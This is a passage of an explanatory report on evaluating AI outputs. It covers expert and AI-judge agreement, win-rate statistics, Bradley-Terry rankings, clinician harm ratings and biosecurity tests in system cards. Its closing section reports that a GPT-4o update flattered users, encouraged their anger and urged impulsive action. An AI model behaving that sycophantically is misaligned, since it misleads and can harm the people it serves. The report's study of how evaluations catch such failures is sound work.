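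Almaghout and colleagues found that professional annotators' MQM marks agreed more with each other (F1 of 0.51, as mentioned earlier) than with those of any of the four models tested (0.39 to 0.44). The gap was wider for minor errors, at 0.33 compared with 0.12 to 0.17. They ran the three open-weight models with reasoning turned off or set to low, which may have lowered those models' scores.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on ESA scores significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language and text type, and significantly worse in 20. Almaghout and colleagues caution that the better results don't show that a model can replace people, because the human agreement it beat was often weak.

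People consistently gave the translations into the wrong kind of Arabic, described earlier, a score of 0, as instructed. The models had the same instruction, but all of them gave high scores, apparently because the translations were otherwise accurate. A majority vote among the models would therefore not have caught the error.

Models may still be useful for finding problems in human annotations. For translations into Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human annotation barely agreed with each other, and Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other. This suggests that something went wrong in one round, but someone has to check, since the model and the round it agreed with could share a mistake.

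### A judge that nearly always chose the reasoning model

Model judges can also differ sharply from people in which output they prefer overall. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by models trained to reason with stories by models without that training. Seven English and psychology students chose between the stories in 60 blinded pairs. The AI judge, a combination of several models, scored each story separately on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity, and the story with the higher average won.

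| Comparison | Human votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the AI judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o, automatic reasoning effort | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o, high reasoning effort | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. The human figure counts individual votes, while the judge makes one choice per pair, so a slight but consistent preference by the judge can give one model nearly every pair. This could explain part of the gap for GPT-5, but not the DeepSeek result, where people slightly preferred the model without reasoning training, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

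The researchers had tested the judge on 97 older stories, including many by weaker models. Its scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.644, better than earlier AI judges had achieved. The new stories were much closer in quality, and the students barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070). The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which GPT-5 tended to write, but the DeepSeek models' sentences were similar in length, so sentence length was not the only reason for the judge's scores.

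A judge that works well on clearly different outputs may therefore fail on closely matched ones. Anyone who uses an AI judge to evaluate new models, as in the automated version of GDPval, needs to check it against new human judgments of those models' outputs.

### When agreement is a poor target

If a model marks something that an expert did not, either could be right. Suppose an output contains ten errors and an expert marks five of them. One model marks all ten, and another marks the expert's five plus five correct sentences. Measured against the expert's marks, both models have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 0.67.

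A third model that marked only the expert's five errors would have a perfect F1 score, although it missed half the errors. Choosing models by their agreement with this expert would favor the model that repeats the expert's omissions.

Kasner and colleagues found that the model marks they had judged correct overlapped with the human marks by only 24%, or 51% if the tags didn't have to match. Many valid marks would therefore have counted as partly or wholly wrong in a comparison with the human annotators.

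Adjudication can distinguish the first two models in the example. Another expert reviews each disputed mark without knowing who made it, and would uphold the first model's five extra marks and reject the second's. Mixing in a few false marks would show whether this expert accepts marks too readily. Models can also be misled by false information, as when a false answer key led the physics monitors to fault sound solutions.

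In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had bilingual specialists check steps that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had flagged as faulty in the reasoning a small model wrote while translating. GPT-5.2 judged each reasoning trace five times, and the researchers kept a flag only if it appeared at least three times. Three specialists per language then checked the flagged steps in 30 traces. By majority vote, they upheld 176 of 189 flags (93.1%) for translations into Urdu but only 29 of 58 (50.0%) for Spanish.

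Most Urdu translations had major errors and most Spanish ones did not, which may explain the difference. A model that flags too much will be right more often when there are more real errors. A success rate measured on a weak model's reasoning could therefore be too optimistic when applied to the reasoning of a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes.

The specialists reviewed only steps that GPT-5.2 had flagged, so the study doesn't show how many errors the model missed. Any adjudication in which reviewers look only at existing marks has this limitation. Organizers can plant errors to measure how many the model and the experts each miss. They should also include passages that they have checked carefully and believe to be sound, since a model that marks everything would find every planted error.

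Planted errors may differ from natural ones. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were harder to find and usually more serious than the natural bugs people had already caught. How organizers select planted errors can also bias the comparison. Keeping only errors that a certain model tends to miss will make that model look worse than it is, and keeping only those that experts notice easily will make the experts look better.

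For a side-by-side evaluation of reasoning, organizers could have an expert and a model separately mark the same set of outputs, including some with planted errors, and send every disagreement to a second expert. The second expert could also read a few outputs in full, including some that neither the first expert nor the model marked. If the model does well, it could take over most of the marking, and organizers could regularly collect a sample of expert judgments to correct its results statistically.

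## Turning verdicts and tags into a result

Suppose annotators make 200 judgments comparing method A with method B. They prefer method A in 110, prefer method B in 70 and call 20 a tie. With a tie counted as half a win, method A's win rate is 60%:

(110 + 0.5 × 20) / 200 = 0.60

This figure is more trustworthy when the judgments come from more separate tasks and people. Readers also need to know what errors the preferred outputs contain before they can tell whether the figure reflects well on method A.

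### The margin of error

To find the margin of error, score each judgment 1 for a win by method A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average score:

variance = (110 × 1² + 20 × 0.5²) / 200 − 0.60² = 0.215

standard error = √(0.215 / 200) ≈ 0.033

The standard error measures how much the win rate would typically vary if organizers repeated the study. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.4 percentage points here, on each side of the win rate, so it runs from about 54% to 66%.

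This calculation treats the judgments as independent, but they may come from 50 tasks with four annotators each. If method A does badly on one task, all four annotators will probably vote against it, and together they provide less information than four verdicts on different tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the correlation between results from the same group to the variance. When every task has *m* judgments and any two judgments of the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With four annotators and a correlation of 0.3:

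clustered standard error = √(0.215 / 200 × (1 + 3 × 0.3)) ≈ 0.045

The interval is now 8.9 points either side of 60%, or about 51% to 69%. The 200 judgments give about as much precision as 105 independent ones. Clustering made the standard error 1.38 times as large in this example. In three real benchmarks that Miller examined, clustering by groups of related questions made it between 1.10 and 3.05 times as large.

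Both intervals rely on a normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 yes-or-no results and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious near 0% and 100%. If a method wins all 20 comparisons, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for simple yes-or-no data, gives 84% to 100%.

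### Comparing more than two methods

The Bradley-Terry model gives each method a strength, *γ*, and uses the strengths to calculate the chance that one method beats another:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

A 60% win rate means that method A's strength in the model is 1.5 times method B's, since 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.60. Only this ratio matters, and with two methods it gives the same information as the win rate.

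The Bradley–Terry model becomes useful when there is a third method. Suppose method A is 1.5 times as strong as B, and B beats C 70% of the time, which makes B 2.33 times as strong as C. A is then 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 times as strong as C and should beat it 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Like Thurstone's law, the model turns choices into distances, but it uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Software finds the strengths that make all the observed verdicts most likely. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that organizers don't need to compare every pair, but a chain of comparisons must connect all the methods.

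The model assumes that a single strength describes each method across all tasks and annotators. With 10 methods, it summarizes 45 pairwise win rates in nine numbers, so it can easily lose detail. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a check that predicts one pair's win rate from the other two pairs' rates, as above, and compares it with the observed rate. If method A beat method C only 55% of the time over many comparisons, a single scale would fit poorly.

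The standard model also assumes independent verdicts, so it doesn't solve the clustering problem. Organizers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, with all their verdicts, and refitting the model. Yang and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of a similar procedure on their legal data.

When the single-scale assumption is wrong, the ranking can depend on which pairs organizers chose to compare. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that frequently compared pairs then have more influence, and that collecting more data doesn't fix this. They weight each verdict by one divided by the probability of choosing that pair, so a verdict on a pair twice as likely to be chosen counts half as much.

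A high rank also doesn't show how large the differences are. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof about preferences that depend on something the model doesn't observe, such as the type of task. It shows that if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the model ranks options by their average chance of winning, not by average value. A method that is slightly better on nine tasks out of ten but gives a dangerous answer on the tenth could therefore rank first.

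### Ties

Organizers can handle the 20 ties in several ways. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three standard rules:

| Rule | Method A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each method | 120 / 200 = 60.0% |
| Leave ties out | 110 / 180 = 61.1% |
| A full win for each method | 130 / 220 = 59.1% |

The rule for counting ties matters little when only 10% of judgments are ties. But under the half-win rule, a method with 40 wins, no losses and 160 ties has the same 60% win rate as one with 110 wins, 70 losses and 20 ties, even though the results are very different. Organizers should therefore report all three counts.

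Davidson's extension of Bradley-Terry gives ties their own probability. It sets the ratio of wins to losses to ties as:

γ_A : γ_B : ν√(γ_A γ_B)

The number *ν* describes how readily annotators call a tie. In the example, γ_A / γ_B is 110 / 70 ≈ 1.57, and *ν* is 20 / √(110 × 70) ≈ 0.23. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if every pair has the same number of comparisons, Davidson's model ranks methods in the same order as a scoring system that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. This supports the half-win rule for ranking.

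A single tie setting may not suit every pair of methods. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The error in fitting ties was over 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs reduced that error about a hundredfold.

How often ties occur also depends on the task. In three datasets of this kind, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that 30% to 40% of comparisons were ties, and that ties were over a third more common on very easy questions and on highly objective ones. A tie on an easy question is weak evidence that two methods are equally good in general. Like the study of Islamic ethics described earlier, Chatbot Arena separates ties from shared failures, with one button for "tie" and another for "both are bad,"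 according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The half-win rule would treat the two the same.

### Circular preferences

Sometimes a majority of annotators pref ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​er method A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose one expert ranks the methods A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single annotator can also have circular preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and clarity in another.

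Bradley-Terry can't represent a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. If C actually beats A 60% of the time, and each pair has equally many comparisons, the best-fitting strengths are all equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, even though annotators preferred one side of each pair 60% of the time.

Some cycles are noise. If three methods are equally good and the majority in each pair is random, two of the eight possible patterns are circular, so a cycle will appear a quarter of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that inconsistencies in AI models' own preferences went beyond noise for every model and dataset tested. Researchers could test expert verdicts in the same way.

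*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) measures the share of cycles in an AI judge's verdicts for each prompt and its rewordings, and discards the versions where that share is too high. This may make sense for an erratic AI judge, but with experts it could remove the tasks on which they value different things. The paper also counts it as a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. That pattern can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

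If expert preferences are circular, the most informative result is a table of win rates for every pair. Organizers who need a single ranking can use the Borda count, which is each method's average win rate against all the others. It doesn't assume that the win rates for every pair fit a single scale, but it would rank three methods in a perfect cycle as equal.

### Reporting errors beside verdicts

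Suppose the annotators in the main example also marked errors. Method A's outputs average 800 words and method B's average 500.

| Measure (hypothetical) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 60% | 40% |
| Errors per output | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Errors per 1,000 words | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Major errors per output | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Major errors per 1,000 words | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Judgments that found at least one major error | 23% | 15% |

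Method A has more errors per output but fewer per 1,000 words. Someone who relies on a whole output is exposed to every error in it, so the rate per output is usually more relevant to safety. The rate per 1,000 words shows whether extra length explains the difference, but padding can lower it.

The difference in major error rates needs its own margin of error. Because each annotator read both outputs, organizers can use Miller's paired method, which analyzes the difference within each judgment. Suppose that annotators marked a major error only in method A's output in 44 of the 200 judgments, only in method B's in 28, and in both in 2. Method A's rate is then 8 percentage points higher, with a margin of 8.2 points if the judgments are independent and about 11 if the correlation within tasks is again 0.3. Both margins are larger than the difference, so these judgments don't establish which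 method makes major errors more often, even though they establish a preference for method A.

Organizers should also cross the verdicts with the errors:

| Verdict (hypothetical) | A has more major errors | Same number | B has more major errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 22 | 66 | 22 | 110 |
| Tie | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| B preferred | 20 | 46 | 4 | 70 |

In 26 judgments, the annotator preferred the output with more major errors. These preferences may still be right. The preferred output may have made its error in a side remark, while the other never answered the question. The count may also be misleading if the other output left out something that nobody highlighted, or if one of its "major" errors was far worse than the rest.

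The annotator may also have responded to length, tone or layout. In this example, method A won half of the judgments in which it had more major errors, while method B won only a seventh of the judgments in which it had more. Something about method A's outputs seems to compensate for serious errors, and their length is an obvious candidate. The written reasons may show whether annotators valued the extra material. A second expert who doesn't know which method wrote which output could then check whether the marked errors are real and would change what a reader does.

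Combining everything into one score would hide these conflicts, and the winner could depend on the weights, as it can with MQM. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a bank's pilot in which two AI models drafted credit memos. In Gemini 2.5's drafts, 1.6% of sentences made claims that the permitted sources didn't support, compared with 3.2% for Llama 4. But Gemini's system caught only 80% of the relevant credit-policy items, compared with 95% for Llama's. Llama had the higher overall score with equal weights (2.59 to 2.45), but Gemini did when unsupported claims and citations were given more weight (2.62 to 2.37). The pilot didn't record sample sizes or margins of error, so it doesn't show which model is better.

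### Planning the study

Organizers can estimate in advance how many judgments they need. Miller's sample-size formula multiplies the variance by a constant and divides by the square of the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 60%, 10 points above an even split, at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.215 / 0.10² ≈ 169 independent judgments

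With four annotators per task and a correlation of 0.3, this becomes about 321 judgments, or 81 tasks. Detecting a win rate of 55% would take four times as many.

A fixed budget goes further with more tasks and fewer annotators on each. With 200 judgments and the same correlation:

| Tasks | Annotators per task | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 2 | 7.3 points |
| 50 | 4 | 8.9 points |
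| 25 | 8 | 11.3 points |

Even with an unlimited number of annotators, 50 tasks would leave a margin of about 7 points. But organizers can't measure agreement with only one annotator per task, so a sensible plan is to use one on most tasks and several on a random subset.

Reusing the same annotators can also widen the interval. If the same four annotators judge all 50 tasks, one person's general liking for method A affects 50 verdicts. If verdicts by the same annotator on different tasks have a correlation of just 0.05, this adds 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 to the earlier factor of 1.9, because each verdict shares its annotator with 49 others. The interval becomes about 47% to 73%, which now includes an even split. The narrower interval is still valid for the preferences of these four people, but not for experts in general.

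One simple check is to remove each annotator in turn and recalculate the result. When Yang and colleagues did this with their 51 lawyers, the share of choices that favored the output meant to be better stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%. With only four annotators, one person can matter far more. If their win rates for method A were 75%, 70%, 65% and 30%, removing the last annotator would raise the average from 60% to 70%.

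Organizers should preregister the tags, severity definitions, tie rule and main comparison by recording them before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they may settle on whichever analysis looks most interesting. With seven tags and a 5% significance level, there is about a 30% chance that at least one tag will show a false difference, if the tests are independent. Organizers can still add a tag for an unexpected error, but they should label the result exploratory and test it on new outputs. Writing the rules down early can also expose mistakes in them. At the bank, it revealed that one metric's minimum was stricter than its target.

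### Keeping disagreement

A 60% win rate could mean that annotators were divided on most tasks, or that they unanimously preferred method A on 30 tasks and method B on the other 20. In the second case, someone choosing a method should look at what distinguishes the two groups of tasks. Organizers can show which case applies by reporting how many tasks split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, along with the win rate based on each annotator's verdicts.

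Each verdict should also stay linked to an anonymous annotator code. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the mix of preferences among different types of annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three outputs.

A majority vote is especially risky for severe errors. If three experts find nothing wrong and a fourth flags a step as false, which would make a safety assurance worthless, the fourth may be right. A severe error marked by only one expert should go to a reviewer, and the published result should show the original marks and the reviewer's decision.

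### Correcting an AI judge with a small expert sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a small expert sample to correct an AI judge's results. Ali and colleagues propose its simplest form for evaluating AI at work. Organizers measure how far the judge differs from the experts on the sample, then subtract that difference from the judge's overall result.

Suppose an AI judge prefers method A in 70% of 2,000 new comparisons. On the 200 comparisons that experts also judged, the AI's figure is 68% and the experts' is 60%:

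corrected win rate = 70% − (68% − 60%) = 62%

The judge's 8-point bias cancels out, leaving its evidence that method A does slightly better on the 2,000 comparisons than on the 200 the experts saw.

This correction removes bias but can add noise. The table shows the margin of error for two hypothetical judges, assuming no ties and one expert verdict per task. The experts' 200 verdicts alone would have a margin of 6.8 points.

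| Judge's agreement with experts | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 68% | 8.0 points | 6.5 points |

The lower rate is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. With a judge like that, the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the AI altogether. A weighted correction avoids this by scaling the judge's contribution:

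corrected win rate = experts' win rate + weight × (judge's win rate on the 2,000 − judge's win rate on the 200)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for the 68% judge is about 0.3. At that weight, its 2,000 verdicts are worth only about 20 extra expert judgments. The 90% judge's verdicts are worth about 270.

Sargent and colleagues extend the method to Bradley-Terry rankings, with a separate weight for each pair of methods being compared. In large samples, their estimate is never less precise overall than a similar one based on human verdicts alone. Such rankings can be so uncertain that, on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's true rank could plausibly have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. In simulations, the extended method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. Sargent and colleagues also prove that unless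 the judge is perfect, organizers must keep collecting some human verdicts on randomly chosen pairs.

The comparisons that experts review must be chosen at random, or organizers must know each comparison's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. If experts see only the cases where the judge was unsure, the judge's bias on those cases may differ from its bias on the rest.

Correcting an LLM judge without human verdicts can make it worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed a judge's preference for length on a set of summaries where length correlated with human quality scores at 0.79. The corrected judge was worse at finding the best summaries.

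Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge toward the experts' verdicts, so any bias the experts share will remain. The same formulas can estimate how often outputs contain major errors, but they work poorly for rare errors. If one output in 200 contains a dangerous step, a random sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of including none. Organizers could have experts check a larger share of the outputs that the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to account for each output's chance of selection.

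## What the comparisons show about safety

A win rate shows which of two methods annotators prefer, but not whether a model's outputs are safe enough for release, because the less dangerous of two dangerous answers still wins the comparison.

Beating an older model does not show that a new model is safe. If the old model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of ten and the new one does so in one out of twenty, the new model may win most comparisons and still be unfit for release.

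### Rare failures

Suppose two methods are equally good, except that method A gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 outputs and loses each of those comparisons. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49.95%. With 200 independent judgments, the margin of error is more than 100 times as large as that change.

A study of this size will probably never include the failure at all. The chance that 200 outputs contain none is:

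(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

If one in 1,000 outputs contains a safety error, experts would need to read about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. At ten minutes per output, this would take 500 hours.

Finding no failures is therefore only weak evidence of safety. If experts find none in *n* outputs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 200 outputs, this limit is 1.5%, which is 15 times the rate in the example.

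### Adding severities, thresholds and targeted samples

Organizers can add some of the missing information. Severity tags let annotators record dangerous errors in both outputs, whichever one they prefer. Organizers can also set an absolute limit on such errors before anyone sees the results. Targeted sampling lets experts spend more of their time on requests where failures are likely.

Targeted sampling can make rare failures much easier to find. Suppose all of method A's failures come from 5% of requests, such as those about medication doses, and 2% of the outputs in that group fail. A sample of 200 outputs from the group then has about a 98% chance of including at least one failure. To estimate the overall rate, organizers multiply the group's rate by its share of requests (2% × 5% = 0.1%). This works only if they know where the failures are. Some of the sample should still be random,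 because it could reveal failures outside the chosen group.

Annotators also have to notice the failures. If they performed like the experts who reviewed ratings of teaching videos, catching 44% of failures and flagging 10% of sound outputs, they would have a 17% chance of missing every real failure in the targeted sample. They would typically catch about two of the four failures and raise about 20 false alarms, so a second expert would need to check the flags.

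With these additions, a side-by-side evaluation can provide evidence about absolute safety, but that evidence comes from the marks and the threshold, and the verdict adds little.

### Clinicians' preferences and harm ratings

The largest direct test of whether experts prefer safer outputs comes from medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 blinded choices that more than 700 clinicians made between AI answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness, and the researchers counted −1 or −2 as a failure. A −1 can mean that an answer might mislead or leaves out something important, so not every failure was dangerous.

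| Model | Preference rank (of 12) | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% |

The most preferred model failed two and a half times as often as the second most preferred. Across the 12 models in the published table, preference rank and failure rate are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.06. A chart in the same paper shows a correlation of −0.64, but calculating it from the table doesn't give that value.

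These differences between models are weak evidence because the models answered different questions. Medical specialties chose models that suited their work, and some models, including GPT-4o, had to interpret images of heart recordings, which was especially difficult. The most preferred model may have received riskier questions than the runner-up.

A better test uses the 5,162 comparisons in which the same clinician chose an answer and rated both for harmlessness:

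| Harmlessness rating of the preferred answer | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 54.0% |
| The same | 42.0% |
| Lower | 4.0% |

When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful than the other, they preferred it about 93% of the time (54 of 58). By this measure, their preferences followed perceived safety quite closely. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the preferred answer had no advantage in harmlessness in 46% of comparisons, but most of these were ties, and two harmless answers should tie.

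That figure may be too favorable. A clinician who liked an answer overall may have rated it as less harmful for that reason, and the ratings can't reflect harms that the clinician missed. Two equally dangerous answers also count as a tie, and the published rates don't separate such ties from ties between harmless answers.

Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than ratings of harmlessness and accuracy did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 compared with 0.551, where a higher number means a better prediction). The two sets of qualities overlap, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both less complete and less safe.

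To give safety more weight, Elhassan and colleagues reversed any choice that conflicted with the clinician's own rating of harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculated the ranking. Such conflicts occurred in at most about 6% of the fully rated comparisons. The adjusted ranking still can't show whether the top model is safe enough to use.

Failure rates also varied by specialty. In pathology, 38.2% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. General surgery had no failures, but clinicians rated only 41 answers there, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%. A model's average failure rate could look acceptable even if many of its pathology answers were harmful or inaccurate.

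### Medical evaluations with and without harm ratings

Some medical evaluations judge each answer against a fixed standard. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. The share of answers with any problem ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. A side-by-side comparison would probably have favored Claude, but patients also need to know how often its answers are unsafe.

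*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a later evaluation, NOHARM, which covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. It found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. The two studies used different questions and definitions of harm, so the higher figure doesn't mean models became more dangerous.

Other blinded studies found that AI outperformed physicians but did not measure harm. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internists read pairs of diagnostic discussions, one by an AI system called CaBot and one by a physician writing for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The internists identified the source correctly in 26% of 62 trials, so the blinding worked well. They rated CaBot higher on the quality of its diagnoses, justifications and citations, and on how well it engaged learners.

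In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 physicians scored answers to 85 cases without knowing who wrote them. Every version of the AI system scored higher than the human physicians on accuracy and completeness. The paper concludes from these scores that the system meets or exceeds current clinical practice.

Neither set of ratings supports such a broad conclusion. Answers can be more accurate and complete on average while one of them still contains an instruction that would injure a patient. Even if none of the 85 cases had a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Both studies could have addressed harm by asking one more question about each answer, such as whether following it could cause serious injury.

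### When experts disagree about harm

An absolute standard is useful only if experts can apply it similarly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had practiced together for 90 minutes and didn't know which model had written each response. They scored each response on five-point scales for eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm.

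Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on all eight ratings. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses, was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation also falls when responses are similar in quality, so it may exaggerate how much the psychiatrists disagreed.

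The experts disagreed more about responses on suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.598 points) than about those on ADHD (0.461 points). The gap is modest, but mistakes in responses about suicidal thoughts can be fatal.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different standards. One looked first for anything that could directly hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not seek help. The third emphasized users' cultural backgrounds and wanted the model to state that it was an AI and not a professional.

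The third psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for how well the model explained its limits, because few included the explicit reminder. The first psychiatrist accepted a suggestion to see a professional as enough. In 163 of the 170 cases where the first gave a 4, the third gave a 2.

A side-by-side verdict could hide this disagreement. If only one response included the reminder, both psychiatrists might prefer that response, and they would appear to agree perfectly. They would still disagree about whether the other response was acceptable, which a developer needs to know before release.

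Experts can agree with each other much more when they use a different tool. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured method to rate how chatbots handled suicide risk, and their agreement was about 0.77. The responses and scales were also different, so the structure may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result is a good reason to replace a broad question about harm with specific ones, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and directed the person to human help.

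Specific questions can't settle every disagreement. For example, organizers should decide before the evaluation starts whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI, because this is a policy choice. If they instead average one psychiatrist's 4 with another's 2, the resulting 3 represents neither psychiatrist's view.

Using AI judges doesn't avoid the problem either. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different models' absolute scores barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042), although each model was fairly consistent with itself.

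### Hazardous knowledge in system cards

Developers publish system cards, also called model cards, to report a model's abilities and risks. Many include tests of whether a model could help someone create biological or chemical weapons. In the examples below, experts help write the questions, grade the work or check an automatic grader, but they don't choose between two hazardous answers.

For OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), specialists in dangerous biological agents helped write long-form questions and detailed rubrics. An AI model graded the answers, and OpenAI checked its grades against a biosecurity expert's. Versions of the models trained not to refuse seemed able to combine relevant information on every stage the test covered. A rubric suits this test because the main concern is whether an answer contains enough information to be dangerous, regardless of how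 it compares with other answers.

Anthropic has run controlled trials that combine a comparison with an absolute standard. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans with a rubric. The grades show how close the plans came to being workable and, when compared between groups, how much Claude helped.

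These two results can support different conclusions. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a similar trial of laboratory protocols. According to a summary titled *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, protocols from the trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was therefore more helpful to someone with bad intentions, but the trial produced no complete protocol. More than 12 experts also tested the model directly and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness.

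Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. But in June 2026, it described its judgment about Claude Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for previous models. It believed the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards.

The expert evidence behind these decisions can come from very few people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, says that the chemical and biological evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one person's standard for what counts as serious help could change the conclusion.

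A win rate can sometimes serve as an absolute threshold. For one biological design task, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) set the level of concern at winning 80% of comparisons with a freely available design tool, and the model fell well short. This win rate is easy to interpret because anyone can already use the other tool and software scores the designs. An 80% win rate against another new language model would be much weaker evidence of danger.

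Outside testers also distinguish between matching earlier models and being safe. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that preliminary versions of an OpenAI model regularly steered risky questions toward safer answers, much as earlier models had, but it hadn't systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards. It concluded that the potential for misuse by experts "remains a critical biosecurity consideration."

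Even answers that experts consider dangerous may not help people much in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. The set was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, or about four people compared with five. The study was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit or harm from AI, and newer models may be more useful. Still, a model that gives better written answers doesn't necessarily make people more capable in a laboratory.

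### What preference tests missed in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had run several kinds of checks before the release:

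| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Tests specifically for sycophancy | None in the release process |

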